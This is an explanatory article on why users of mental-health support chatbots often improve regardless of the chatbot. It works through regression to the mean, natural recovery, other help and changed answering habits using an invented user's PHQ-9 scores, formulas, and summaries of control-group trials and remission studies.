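# Regression to the mean and crisis-timed help-seeking in mental-health chatbot outcome data

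## Why users of a support chatbot often improve whatever it does

A support chatbot is a program people talk to, mostly by typing, about low mood, worry or loneliness. People who start using one often feel better a few weeks later, and companies like to report that improvement. Some of it, possibly most, would have happened without the chatbot. People tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual, and they will probably feel less bad a month later. Part of this is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to their usual level at the next measurement, even if nothing causes the change.

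Ruth, an invented user, downloads a chatbot in a bad week. She is sleeping poorly, work is going wrong and she has stopped answering her friends' messages. The app starts with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often each of nine symptoms of depression, such as little interest or pleasure in doing things, has bothered her over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Ruth scores 16. Four weeks and a dozen conversations later, she fills in the form again and scores 11.

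Ruth's before-and-after change, meaning her score at follow-up compared with her own score at the start, is a 5-point improvement that moves her down a severity band. That looks like a good result, because clinicians usually take 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms, and a change of 5 points as clinically relevant. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a Swedish trial, uses both conventions. Judging the chatbot, though, would require her counterfactual outcome, the score she would have had on the same day without it, which nobody ever observes.

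### Where the five points could have come from

*Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) lists five sources of change during a treatment: the treatment's specific effect, non-specific effects such as attention and expectation, spontaneous remission, regression to the mean, and other factors unrelated to the treatment. For chatbot users, the last category covers two different things, other help and changed answering habits, so the list below has six sources.

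Ruth's chatbot may have worked. Many such programs teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to test the thoughts that keep them low, and perhaps one of these exercises got her sleeping again. Developers hope to measure this effect.

A user may also feel better because the chatbot answered at two in the morning, or because she had finally sought help and expected it to work. Drug researchers study expectation with a placebo, an inactive pill. Kirsch, in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, cites a consensus statement by 29 placebo researchers that distinguishes the placebo response from the placebo effect. The placebo response is all the change that follows an inactive treatment, including whatever would have happened anyway. The placebo effect is only the part caused by expectation and similar mechanisms. Attention is much of what a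 chatbot offers, so a company could reasonably count the benefit of attention as part of the chatbot's effect, but a researcher testing whether the exercises help would need to separate it out.

Users may also improve through natural recovery, which is real improvement that happens without the treatment under study. For a diagnosed disorder, clinicians also call it spontaneous remission. Depressive episodes end, and so do quarrels and terrible months at work. The review *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* points out that an illness that comes and goes gives patients and practitioners many chances to credit a useless remedy for an improvement.

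Other help is easy to overlook because it often starts at the same time as the chatbot. In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) studied patients who improved between signing up for an online therapy clinic and starting the therapy, before its content could have affected them. One explanation they consider is that symptoms, once bad enough, set off several responses at once. A person who seeks care may also take sick leave or lean on friends, and people around her may step in without being asked. The week that led Ruth to download the app may also have led her to call her sister.

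Finally, Ruth may have changed how she answers, even if she feels no different. Huhn and colleagues list several reasons this happens. People may overstate their symptoms at first, knowingly or not, because they want to be taken seriously or because the questionnaire leads them to think that only high scores earn help. The questions can upset or puzzle a person the first time and seem routine the second. After a treatment, people may report milder symptoms out of gratitude. Huhn and colleagues also mention that the assessment may do some good by itself, which comes close to real treatment, since people come away with a better understanding of their symptoms or with ideas they got from the questions.

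That leaves regression to the mean, which needs a longer explanation.

### Regression to the mean and natural recovery

The statistician Stephen Senn demonstrates the mechanism with simulated blood-pressure readings in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (2011). He generated two readings for each of 1,000 imaginary people, with no treatment in between. The group's average stayed close to 90 both times, though individual readings rose or fell. He then followed up only the 285 people whose first reading was above 95, a common cutoff for high blood pressure, as a clinic would. Their average fell by more than 2 points because the selection left out people whose readings went from normal to high, which would have offset the fall.

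An app's records have the same gap. Someone who felt fine in March and terrible in April first appears in them in April, as a new user with a high score. Huhn and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a clinic. A patient's symptoms fluctuate around her usual level, and the clinic's data begin when they become severe enough for her to seek care.

Ruth's first score could be above her usual level for two reasons. One is measurement noise. If she hesitates between "several days" and "more than half the days" on four of the nine questions and picks the higher-scoring answer each time, she adds four points without being any more depressed. Researchers gauge this noise with the retest correlation, which measures how closely people's scores at two times agree without treatment. The lower it is, the larger the regression to the mean. *Psychosocial hazards, posttraumatic stress disorder, complex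 posttraumatic stress disorder, depression, and anxiety*, a study of British rail workers, cites a retest correlation of 0.84 for the PHQ-9 over 48 hours. That is good for a questionnaire but short of perfect agreement, even though two forms completed two days apart cover nearly the same fortnight. Ruth's two forms, completed four weeks apart, cover fortnights that do not overlap.

The other reason is that her mood itself goes up and down. Suppose her score has hovered around 11 for years, with an occasional bad fortnight at 16. She downloads the app in one of those fortnights and is back at 11 a month later. She does feel better, but her usual level hasn't changed, and she will probably have another fortnight at 16.

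Writers disagree about whether to call this second case, a real swing in mood, regression to the mean. Huhn and colleagues keep the term for measurement error alone, with good reason, because error can vanish at the next measurement, whereas a real swing takes days or weeks to subside. If real swings explain the drop in scores, people who wait longer should improve more, but in their Swedish data the length of the wait mattered only a little. Other statisticians use the term for both. The wider sense is more useful for chatbots, because users choose when to start, and a bad fortnight and a gloomy run of answers raise the first score in the same way.

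Natural recovery can produce the same scores for a different reason. Suppose instead that Ruth has been in a depressive episode since the winter, and that 16 is her usual score while it lasts. During the four weeks the episode lifts, and her usual score falls to 11 and may keep falling. She would have shown the same drop if she had downloaded the app in an average week of the episode. Here her illness has changed, whereas in the earlier example only the timing of the first questionnaire was unusual.

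A drop from 16 to 11 fits regression to the mean and spontaneous recovery equally well, and it also fits a chatbot that worked. Real cases can involve more than one of these. An illness that flares and settles over a few months can count as one fluctuating condition or as a series of recoveries, depending on how long someone observes it. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, a review of trials that compared a treatment, a placebo and no treatment, treats regression to the mean as part of spontaneous improvement. The distinction matters little for judging the chatbot, which caused neither, but it matters a lot for Ruth.

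The Victorian scientist Francis Galton first noticed regression to the mean in seeds. The offspring of unusually large seeds were smaller than their parents, and the offspring of very small seeds were larger. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. On average, the children were only two-thirds as far from the population's average as their parents were. Galton thought this happened because the more ordinary heights of earlier ancestors diluted the parents' influence. But his data also showed the effect in the other direction. The parents of an exceptionally tall man were, on average, only a third as far from the population's average as he was, and inheritance from earlier ancestors can't explain that. As Senn stresses, the effect is statistical and has no special connection with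 heredity. It occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and cases are selected by their value on one of them.

The regression fallacy is crediting such a return to normal to whatever someone did in between. Senn gives the example of an engineer who picks the road junctions with the worst accident records, does something to them and compares the figures before and after. He remarks that, by this method, sacrificing a chicken at the junction would also appear to work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman met the fallacy among flight instructors, who had seen cadets fly worse after praise and better after being shouted at. Their observation was correct, but they drew the wrong lesson about how to teach, because they had praised unusually good flying and shouted after unusually bad flying.

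### Scales, effect sizes and comparison groups

Studies of chatbots mostly rely on a few short questionnaires. Besides the PHQ-9, they use the PHQ-8, which omits the question about thoughts of death or self-harm and so runs from 0 to 24, and the GAD-7, which measures anxiety from 0 to 21. On all three, 10 or more is the usual cut-off for moderate symptoms. *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* reports that, judged against interviews with mental-health professionals, this cut-off on the PHQ-9 identifies 88% of the people whom the professionals diagnose and correctly rules out 88% of the rest.

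Many studies also use a cut-off of this kind to decide who may take part, which adds a second round of selection to users' own self-selection. As Huhn and colleagues describe, some people whose true level is just under the cut-off get in because error raised their score above it, while some whose true level is just over it are excluded because error lowered theirs. The group therefore starts with an average score higher than its true average. No cut-off is applied at the second measurement, so the excess disappears.

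Because questionnaires have different ranges, researchers convert differences into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. Researchers write it as *d*, or as *g* when they correct it for small samples. Tong and colleagues follow the common convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

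An effect size (*d*) is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so it depends on which averages are compared. Suppose a hundred chatbot users have an average symptom score of 15, with a standard deviation of 5, and average 12 four weeks later. The effect size within the group is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6, which counts as moderate. If a hundred similar people without the chatbot went from 15 to 13, the two groups would differ at the end by only one point, an effect size of 0.2. The 0.6 measures the users' total change, while the 0.2 estimates how much the chatbot contributed. Both are reported as *d*, so readers who see "*d* = 0.6" in a summary need to check whether it involves a comparison group.

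A single-arm study has no comparison group, so it can report only how much its users' scores changed. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the chatbot and who joins a control group that gets something else or nothing. This spreads people who are having a bad fortnight, and people whose episode is about to lift, about evenly across both groups. Both groups then regress to the mean and recover to about the same degree, so the difference between them excludes that shared improvement. The effect of other help is less certain to cancel out, since people who don't get the chatbot may look for a substitute. Senn complains that even researchers who have a control group often look at the change within each group when they should compare the groups at the end.

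What the control group gets determines which of the six sources of improvement remain in the comparison. People in a waiting-list control group get the intervention after the trial ends. Comparing chatbot users with them still mixes the effects of attention and expectation with the chatbot's own effect. Grateful answers also remain because, as Tong and colleagues note, participants in psychological trials know immediately which group they are in. Another option is care as usual, where people continue with whatever their doctor or local service provides. A sham program that gives similar attention without the exercises removes more of these sources. Senn argues that a trial needs three groups, including one that gets nothing, to measure the effect of attention and expectation separately. Few trials have had three such groups.

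This matters for conversational AI because developers have begun to look past whether a user liked an answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has written that it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, and Slingshot, the maker of a support chatbot named Ash, describes reinforcement learning from "both immediate and longer-term signals". Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to follow up with consenting users days or weeks later and, where the measures prove valid, train on the results. But Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, warn that such outcomes are hard to attribute to anything in particular that a model did. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy, its way of choosing what to say, to increase a number called the reward. The simplest reward for later wellbeing is before-and-after change,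 which would give the system five points for Ruth in every version of her story.

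## How large regression to the mean is: the arithmetic

Ruth's score fell by 5 points. Estimating how far regression to the mean alone would lower a score like hers requires four numbers: the average score among all the people who might have started using the chatbot (μ), the standard deviation of their scores (σ), the retest correlation between the first questionnaire and the follow-up (ρ), and the lowest score at which a person is admitted (c).

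The method for calculating the size of regression to the mean dates from the 1970s. Gardner and Heady (1973) modelled each measurement as a fixed personal level plus a random error. Johnson and George (1991) summarise and extend this model in *Effect of regression to the mean in the presence of within-subject variability*. In *How much of the placebo 'effect' is really statistical regression?*, Senn (1988) credits the formula for the effect in people above a cut-off to a 1976 paper by Davis. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) restated the formula for epidemiologists in *Regression to the mean*, and the CBU statistics Wiki gives their equation as a few lines of code in *Computing the regression to the mean effect*.

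### The formula for a cut-off

If scores in the pool follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution with the same average μ and the same spread on both occasions, an untreated person whose first score is x has an expected second score of μ + ρ(x − μ), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. On average, people keep a fraction ρ of their distance from the pool's average, so the expected fall is (1 − ρ)(x − μ). If μ is 10 and ρ is 0.6, people who first score 16 will average 13.6 the second time, a fall of 2.4 points.

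A trial with an entry cut-off admits everyone above it, so the next step is to find how far those people lie above μ on average. Express the cut-off in standard deviations, as z = (c − μ)/σ. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) the share of people below z, so that 1 − Φ(z) is the share above. To average the scores in the upper tail, add up t·φ(t) for every t beyond z, which comes to exactly φ(z), and divide by the share of people there. The people above the cut-off therefore lie σ·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) above μ on average. They lose a fraction 1 − ρ of that distance:

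expected fall = (1 − ρ) · σ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Senn's letter corrected an article by McDonald, Mazzuca and McCabe, who had used (μ − c)(1 − ρ) as the expected change for the whole group. That expression gives the expected change for someone who scores exactly at the cut-off, and nearly everyone admitted scores higher than that. When the cut-off equals the pool's average, it wrongly gives an expected change of zero for the group.

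The correct version is accurate if the scores are normally distributed. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, simulated the medical costs of 10,000 people over two years, with a yearly average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350, and followed the most expensive fifth. Their average cost fell by $1,417 when the correlation between the two years was 0.25, by $945 when it was 0.50, and by $472 when it was 0.75. The formula matched each figure to within a dollar. Costs in the other four-fifths rose just enough to keep the overall average unchanged.

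### An example with the PHQ-9

Suppose the people who might download a support app have PHQ-9 scores that average 10, with a standard deviation of 6 and a four-week retest correlation of 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, though 0.6 is a reasonable guess for depression scores. Tong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.59 between the scores before and after, a value they took from earlier work. The app admits people who score 10 or more.

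Here z is 0, φ(0) is 0.399 and half the pool qualifies, so the ratio is 0.798. The entrants average 10 + 6 × 0.798, or 14.8. Four weeks later, without any treatment, regression to the mean has lowered their average by 1.9 points, to 12.9.

That 1.9 points is less than half of the clinically relevant 5 points, but it looks bigger as an effect size. Because the cut-off removed everyone with low scores, the entrants' scores have a standard deviation of only 3.6, compared with 6 in the pool. Dividing 1.9 by 3.6 gives *d* = 0.53, a moderate effect by the usual convention. By the follow-up, when scores can fall below 10, the entrants' standard deviation has risen to 5.3. Dividing the same 1.9 points by the square root of the average of the two variances (squared standard deviations) gives *d* = 0.42, and dividing by the pool's standard deviation gives 0.32.

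Many individual scores change by more than the average. Under the same assumptions, about 27% of entrants improve by 5 points or more, about 8% get worse by as much, and nearly 30% drop below 10. A company whose chatbot had no effect could therefore truthfully report that more than a quarter of its users improved by a clinically relevant amount and that nearly 30% no longer had moderate symptoms. About three in ten people who start at 16 would score 11 or less four weeks later, so Ruth's result would not be unusual.

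The table shows the expected fall in points for different cut-offs and retest correlations in the same pool. The effect size in brackets is that fall divided by the entrants' own standard deviation at the start.

| Lowest score admitted | Entrants' average | Entrants' standard deviation | Fall if ρ = 0.4 | Fall if ρ = 0.6 | Fall if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 (0.28) | 0.8 (0.19) | 0.4 (0.09) |
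| 10 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 (0.79) | 1.9 (0.53) | 1.0 (0.26) |
| 15 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 5.0 (1.78) | 3.3 (1.19) | 1.7 (0.59) |

Raising the cut-off increases the effect size because entrants' average fall grows and the spread of their scores shrinks. With entry at 15 and a retest correlation of 0.6, untreated people would show *d* = 1.19, well past the threshold for a large effect. Even in the column with the highest retest correlation, they would show *d* = 0.59.

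Companies can't simply look up their own row in the table, because the size of the effect depends heavily on the scores of people who never appear in the app's records, and companies rarely know those scores. Suppose the whole pool averages 6, with the same spread and correlation as before. People admitted at 10 or more would then average 13.6 at the start, not far from the 14.8 of the original example, so the two groups would look much alike at the app's first screening. But the expected fall would be 3.0 points, about one and a half times the fall in the original example.

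### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers from 0 to 27, so they can't be exactly normally distributed. A normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6 would put about 5% of people below zero. For a pool with a mean of 6, the share below zero would be 16%, so the estimate of 3.0 points is rough. In the general population, most people score low and a minority score far higher, so the distribution has a long upper tail.

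Treating whole-number scores as continuous changes the result little. Admitting people who score 10 or more amounts to cutting the continuous curve at 9.5, which lowers the expected fall in the main example from 1.9 points to 1.8. The limits of the scale matter more for extreme scores, since a person who scores 27 can only stay there or go down.

A long tail can cause a much larger error. Linden tested the formula on 118 members of a control group in a study of health coaching at a large organisation. They rated their physical health twice, three months apart, on a scale where higher is better, and got no coaching in between. For the 34 who scored 44.25 or less at the start, the formula predicted a rise of 3.4 points, but their average rose by 8.3, from 36.7 to 44.9.

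Part of the gap arose because the starting scores did not follow a bell curve. A bell curve with this group's average and spread would have put about 17 people below the cut-off, with an average score of 40.0. The actual group below the cut-off had 34 people, who averaged 3.4 points lower. Using their actual starting average raises the predicted gain only to 4.2 points. Most of the gap remains because these people moved back further than the whole group's correlation of 0.74 would imply. With only 34 people, the uncertainty is considerable, and Linden's 95% interval for the formula's shortfall is 1.1 to 8.7 points. Linden also counts the whole gain as regression to the mean, although some of these people may have recovered naturally from an illness during those three months.

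Medical costs have an even longer tail, and they show how much a skewed measure can change. Linden describes health plan members with one of three chronic illnesses over two years when no programme for those illnesses was running. Depending on the illness, the most expensive fifth cost between about $20,000 and $27,000 each in the first year and between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. All of this suggests that the formula gives a first estimate for depression questionnaires, which could easily be too low for people with severe symptoms.

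### When people choose their own moment

The formula assumes that people enter only if their score passes a fixed cut-off, but many support apps admit anyone, and users decide when to start. If they start in their worst weeks, their average score will still fall afterwards.

A simple model treats mood as drifting around a personal average and gradually returning to it. Suppose the correlation between a person's mood one week and the next is 0.8. Her distance from her usual level a week from now will then be, on average, 80% of what it is today. New ups and downs keep occurring, but they cancel out on average. Someone who starts 6 points worse than usual can expect to be 4.8 points worse after one week, 3.8 after two, 3.1 after three and 2.5 after four. The expected improvement is 2.2 points after two weeks, 3.5 after four and 5.0 after eight.

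The gain shrinks each week, from 1.2 points in the first to 0.6 in the fourth and about 0.25 in the eighth. On a chart, this looks like the effect of a program that helps quickly and then holds its gains, or one that teaches its most useful exercises first. An app that follows its users for four weeks will also show a larger improvement than an identical app that follows them for two. The PHQ-9 would blur the early part of the curve, because a form completed after one week still covers some of the bad days before the download.

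The weekly correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If moods changed faster, with a correlation of 0.5, the 6-point gap would close by 5.6 points in four weeks. With a correlation of 0.95, which would suit a long depressive episode better, it would close by only 1.1 points.

This model and the cut-off formula can use the same numbers. The variances of independent sources add up, so the variance of the pool in the main example, 6 × 6 or 36, can be split among them. If 15 of that comes from differences between people's usual levels, 16 from passing moods that fade with a weekly correlation of 0.8, and 5 from random noise in how people answer, the retest correlation is 0.83 after two days and 0.60 after four weeks. The first is close to the 0.84 cited for 48 hours in the study of rail workers, and the second matches the example. Johnson and George proposed this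 kind of model when they added correlated ups and downs within a person to Gardner and Heady's independent errors.

People who pass the cut-off average 4.8 points above the pool's mean. On this division, 2.0 of those points come from a higher usual level, 2.1 from a passing mood and 0.7 from noise. Over four weeks they lose 1.9 points, made up of all the noise and 1.3 points of the mood, and they would never lose more than 2.8 however long the study ran. The person who came in at her own low loses 3.5 points in four weeks and eventually all 6, because her whole gap was temporary.

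A survey reaches people on days the researchers chose, so good weeks turn up as often as bad ones. A company that puts a retest correlation from ordinary survey data into the formula will therefore underestimate the fall in scores if its users start using the chatbot in their worst weeks.

### Why the worst-off seem to benefit most

Regression to the mean also links how bad people feel at the start to how much they improve. Each extra point on the starting score adds 1 − ρ to a person's expected fall, which is 0.4 of a point when ρ is 0.6. At that ρ, the correlation between starting score and improvement across the whole pool is 0.45, even without treatment.

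Even if the chatbot did nothing, entrants who started with more severe symptoms would improve more on average. In the usual severity bands, those who start between 10 and 14 (moderate) would improve by 0.9 points, those between 15 and 19 by 2.8, and those at 20 or more (severe) by 5.0, enough for the average person in the severe band to reach the threshold for a clinically relevant change. A developer who saw these figures might conclude that the chatbot works best for severe depression and steer severely depressed people towards it, perhaps in place of a doctor. Among Tong and colleagues' control participants, those with severe symptoms at the start also had a large long-term reduction (*g* = −1.09).

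Researchers have long mistaken regression to the mean for real change. Kelly and Price (2005) recount how Secrist concluded in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933) that all companies were converging towards mediocrity, and how prominent economists repeated the error long after Hotelling had pointed it out. In physiology and psychology, the pattern is known as the "law of initial values", as *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) notes. The same paper warns that even latent change score models, which try to estimate true change behind noisy scores, remain vulnerable when researchers have only two measurements per person. An app has only two if it collects one form at the start and another at the end.

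*Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* (Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called mathematical coupling. Change is the follow-up score minus the starting score, so comparing change with the starting score uses the starting score twice. If Ruth ticks a box too high on the first form, the mistake makes her look both worse off at the start and more improved at follow-up.

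Researchers still have no settled way of dealing with this. Bouka and colleagues examined 102 observational studies of changes in body weight, blood pressure and similar measures. Of these, 49% adjusted for the starting value, 44% did not, and 7% reported both versions. Few explained their choice. Baseline adjustment is disputed outside randomised trials, so neither choice is clearly careless.

A chatbot could still help severely affected people more. To test this, a researcher would need to check whether improvement rises more steeply with starting severity among people who got the chatbot than among similar people who didn't.

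### Taking more than one baseline

An average of several scores should depend less on chance than a single score, so Gardner and Heady recommended repeated measurements. In the formula, the part of the variance that changes from one occasion to the next (14.4 out of 36 in the main example) is divided by the number of baseline measurements. If the app admits people on the average of two questionnaires, the expected fall is 1.1 points instead of 1.9. With three questionnaires it is 0.7, and with four it is 0.6.

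Those figures hold only if each questionnaire samples the person's ups and downs independently. Senn objected in his letter that measurements taken over a short period before treatment can't be treated as a random sample of the whole period up to the follow-up. Four questionnaires within a day or two would average out the noise in the answers but not a bad mood that lasts all week. With the variance divided into usual level, mood and noise, they would cut the expected fall only to about 1.5 points.

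McDonald, Mazzuca and McCabe had suggested another remedy, admitting people on one measurement and judging change from a second one taken before treatment. Selection can't have inflated the noise in the second score, so this would remove the effect if noise were the only cause. Senn showed that the effect vanishes only if the first score correlates equally well with the second and with the follow-up. He doubted that this could ever be so for a series of measurements over time, since scores taken closer together usually agree better. In the example, a second questionnaire one week after the first, with a follow-up four weeks after that, would still show a fall of about 1.0 point, roughly half the original effect.

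People who download an app because they are in distress won't want to spend a month filling out forms before it responds. A score from before the bad week would help more, and some people will have one from a school survey, a doctor's visit, or earlier use of the same app.

### When the effect is close to zero

Regression is very small when symptoms are chronic and stable, because the people who score 16 today are mostly people who always score about 16, and ρ is close to 1. With a retest correlation of 0.95, the expected fall in the main example is only 0.2 points. But answers are noisy even when the illness is stable. If all the variance from passing moods came instead from lasting differences between people, the 5 units of noise would still produce a fall of 0.7 points. A person with long-standing depression may well look for help in one of its worse weeks, and then the gradual return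 applies to her too.

The effect also disappears if people aren't selected by their score, since it comes from choosing a non-random sample, as Morton and Torgerson point out in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care*. If a university gave a chatbot to every student on the same date, and they all completed both questionnaires, the average score would stay about the same, as it did for the full thousand in Senn's blood-pressure simulation, unless something else, such as exams, changed it. The same goes for a group chosen by lottery, or one that joins for a reason unconnected with mood, such as getting the app free with a new phone.

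Weak selection produces little regression to the mean. In Linden's control group, the people who scored above the cut-off for poor physical health showed no change over the three months, because their average was already close to the whole group's. People who start on an unusually good day should get worse. An app that recruits mostly in the hopeful first week of January could find its users' symptom scores rising by February, and its developers would be wrong to blame the chatbot.

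## What happens to distressed people who get no chatbot

The arithmetic uses assumed numbers for people nobody has measured. Randomised trials offer firmer evidence because they follow people who wanted a digital treatment but were randomly assigned not to get it. Tong and colleagues gathered 107 such trials from 2003 to 2021, most of which tested online cognitive behavioural therapy courses for adults with depressive symptoms. They calculated the before-and-after change among the 11,803 people in the control groups.

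People in the control groups improved. Within eight weeks of the start, their symptoms had changed by *g* = −0.36 (negative values mean fewer symptoms). The change from the start was −0.55 at 9 to 24 weeks and −0.81, which counts as large, at 25 to 48 weeks, then levelled off at −0.77. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points, the first three figures are improvements of about 1.8, 2.7 and 4 points. Some trials in which the control group improved little seem to be missing from the published record. When Tong and colleagues adjusted for this, −0.55 shrank to −0.40 and −0.81 to −0.57. They found no sign of missing trials in the earliest and latest figures.

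The rise over the year is hard to interpret because different trials supply the figures for different periods. The eight-week figure comes from 72 control groups, the 25-to-48-week figure from 24, and the last from only nine. Waiting lists have usually ended by the later dates, so most people in the later data were receiving care as usual.

### What the control groups received

People who got no chatbot usually got some other help. In the trials that reported it, about 45% of control participants were taking antidepressants. Tong and colleagues sorted the control groups by what the researchers gave them or allowed them. Some people got information, such as a leaflet or a website, on top of their usual care. Others got a sham program, or an "active" control expected to do some good, such as a discussion forum or talks with a supportive therapist. A few groups only answered repeated questions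 about their mood. In clinics, a group counted as a waiting list only if its members could not see a therapist or get other professional treatment while they waited, and otherwise as care as usual.

The table gives the change in each kind of group, and then in trials whose participants started with mild, moderate or severe symptoms. A dash means fewer than two groups had data.

| Control group | Up to 8 weeks | 9–24 weeks | 25–48 weeks | Over 48 weeks |
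|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.36 | −0.55 | −0.81 | −0.77 |
| Waiting list | −0.23 | −0.29 | – | – |
| Care as usual | −0.39 | −0.65 | −0.95 | −0.83 |
| Information | −0.53 | −0.59 | −0.41 | – |
| Sham program | −0.46 | −0.61 | – | – |
| Active control | −0.21 | −0.54 | −0.65 | – |
| Repeated monitoring | – | −0.52 | – | – |
| Mild symptoms at start | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.47 | – |
| Moderate symptoms | −0.32 | −0.60 | −0.89 | −0.78 |
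| Severe symptoms | −0.57 | −0.70 | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Care as usual produced the largest change, and by 25 to 48 weeks that change matched the lower end of what treated participants achieve in trials of digital programs. Only 2 of the 44 studies that used care as usual described it in detail, so what it consisted of is mostly unknown.

The change in symptoms over the first eight weeks differed clearly by severity, as regression to the mean would predict. In the trials of people with mild symptoms, the early change was too small to distinguish from zero. Tong and colleagues suggest a floor effect, meaning that people with few symptoms have little room to improve. The −1.09 for severe symptoms after 48 weeks comes from only two groups, totaling 354 people.

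### How far to trust the averages

Trials often don't report their own correlation, so Tong and colleagues assumed 0.59, the median from 123 earlier studies. The assumption matters most when a trial reports only the mean and standard deviation of individual changes, because an analyst then needs the correlation to calculate the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if a control group improves by 2 points on average and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 5, the effect size is 0.36 at a correlation of 0.59, 0.25 at 0.8, and 0.44 at 0.4.

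Results also varied between trials far more than chance would explain. I², the share of that variation not due to chance, exceeded 90% in all four periods, and anything above 75% is usually considered high. Age, sex and education together did not account for the differences. After adjusting for them, the variance between trials in the first eight weeks was 0.091, a standard deviation of 0.30. If control groups' results follow a bell curve around the average of −0.36, 95% of them would fall between about −0.95 and +0.23. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular app's users, who might improve a great deal without the app or get slightly worse.

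Dropout probably makes the averages too favourable. About 80% of control participants still answered at the end of the treatment period, and 67% at the second follow-up. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) reports data on the effect of such gaps from two new English therapy services, which asked patients to complete the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session and other forms less often. Effect sizes on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 were on average 1.72 times as large for patients who had completed one of the other forms both before and after treatment as for those who hadn't. These patients were in treatment, but control participants who stop answering may well also improve less than those who continue.

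### What the change is made of

Regression to the mean alone could produce a change as large as the one in the first eight weeks. In the previous section's invented PHQ-9 pool, it produced an effect size of 0.42, calculated from the spread of scores at both dates. Tong and colleagues treat the improvement on waiting lists as a mix of regression and spontaneous recovery, which their data can't separate.

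Tong and colleagues recount earlier work by Cuijpers and co-workers on face-to-face supportive therapy, in which the therapist offers no particular technique. Cuijpers's team attributed nearly a third of the improvement to spontaneous remission and nearly half to non-specific factors such as attention. The share attributed to spontaneous remission presumably includes regression to the mean.

Help from elsewhere may explain some of the gap between care as usual and waiting lists, which was 0.16 in the first eight weeks and 0.36 between 9 and 24 weeks. This comparison is loose because, although each trial assigned treatment at random, researchers chose the type of control group, and a clinic's patients may differ from volunteers who answered an advertisement.

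Answering repeated questionnaires might also improve scores. The four monitored groups improved by 0.52 between 9 and 24 weeks, compared with 0.29 for people on waiting lists. Only 192 people were monitored, so the uncertainty is wide, and the ranges for the two figures overlap. Even if the difference is real, it could reflect changed answering habits as easily as better moods.

People with a sham program improved about twice as much as people on waiting lists in the first eight weeks, which is consistent with an effect of hope and attention. Active controls improved by only 0.21 in the same weeks, no more than the people who were waiting. That fits poorly with the view of Tong and colleagues that almost any activity may relieve depression, whatever its content, although only four active control groups had data.

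### How many untreated people recover

Researchers count remissions to estimate how likely a depressed person is to get well, which an average fall in symptoms doesn't measure. Remission usually means that a person no longer meets the criteria for the diagnosis or scores below a cut-off. In *Estimating remission from untreated major depression*, Whiteford, Harris and colleagues (2012) fitted a statistical model to 19 studies of untreated people, some on waiting lists and some in observational cohorts. They estimated that 23% of untreated adults recruited in primary care would remit within three months, 32% within six and 53% within a year. Remission was less likely for older adults and people on waiting lists, and more likely for children and adolescents.

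These are the model's estimates for people who already had depression when a study found them. Recruiting this way favours long episodes, because a researcher who visits a clinic on one day will mostly miss people whose depression lasted only a few weeks. Someone like Ruth, who downloads an app in the first bad fortnight, may have better odds of recovery. But Whiteford and colleagues warn that their samples probably contained too many mild and moderate cases, so severely depressed people may have worse odds. The estimates are also least certain for the early weeks, when most apps do their follow-up. *Empirical evidence for definitions of episode, remission, recovery, relapse and recurrence*, a review of how researchers define the stages of depression, notes that Whiteford and colleagues had little data from short follow-ups.

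Other estimates vary widely. *Observational studies of depression in primary care* lists recovery rates of 65–71% after six months but 32–67% after twelve. The later range is lower because the studies recruited and diagnosed people in different ways. Several had fewer than 40 patients with major depression. Posternak and co-workers, cited in *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, put the median length of an untreated depression at 23 weeks or more. If the true figure is close to 23 weeks, recovery is somewhat faster than in Whiteford's model, in which only a third of people are well after 26 weeks.

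Roach, Sureshkumar and colleagues (2023) searched 17,250 references for *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* and found five usable studies, with 1,011 participants aged 12 to 19 at the start. After a year without specific treatment, 54% had recovered, with individual studies ranging from 47% to 64%. Roach and colleagues describe these results as fairly consistent, but calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 34% to 74%. Only one of the five studies looked at anxiety, and 48% of its participants recovered.

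All five studies recruited in schools or other places of education, so the participants had not come looking for help in a bad week. They still had to score above a threshold or have a diagnosis, so some regression to the mean is still possible. The studies measured people only twice, a year apart. A teenager who recovered in March and relapsed in November would count as never having recovered, and some people counted as recovered may have relapsed soon after the second measurement.

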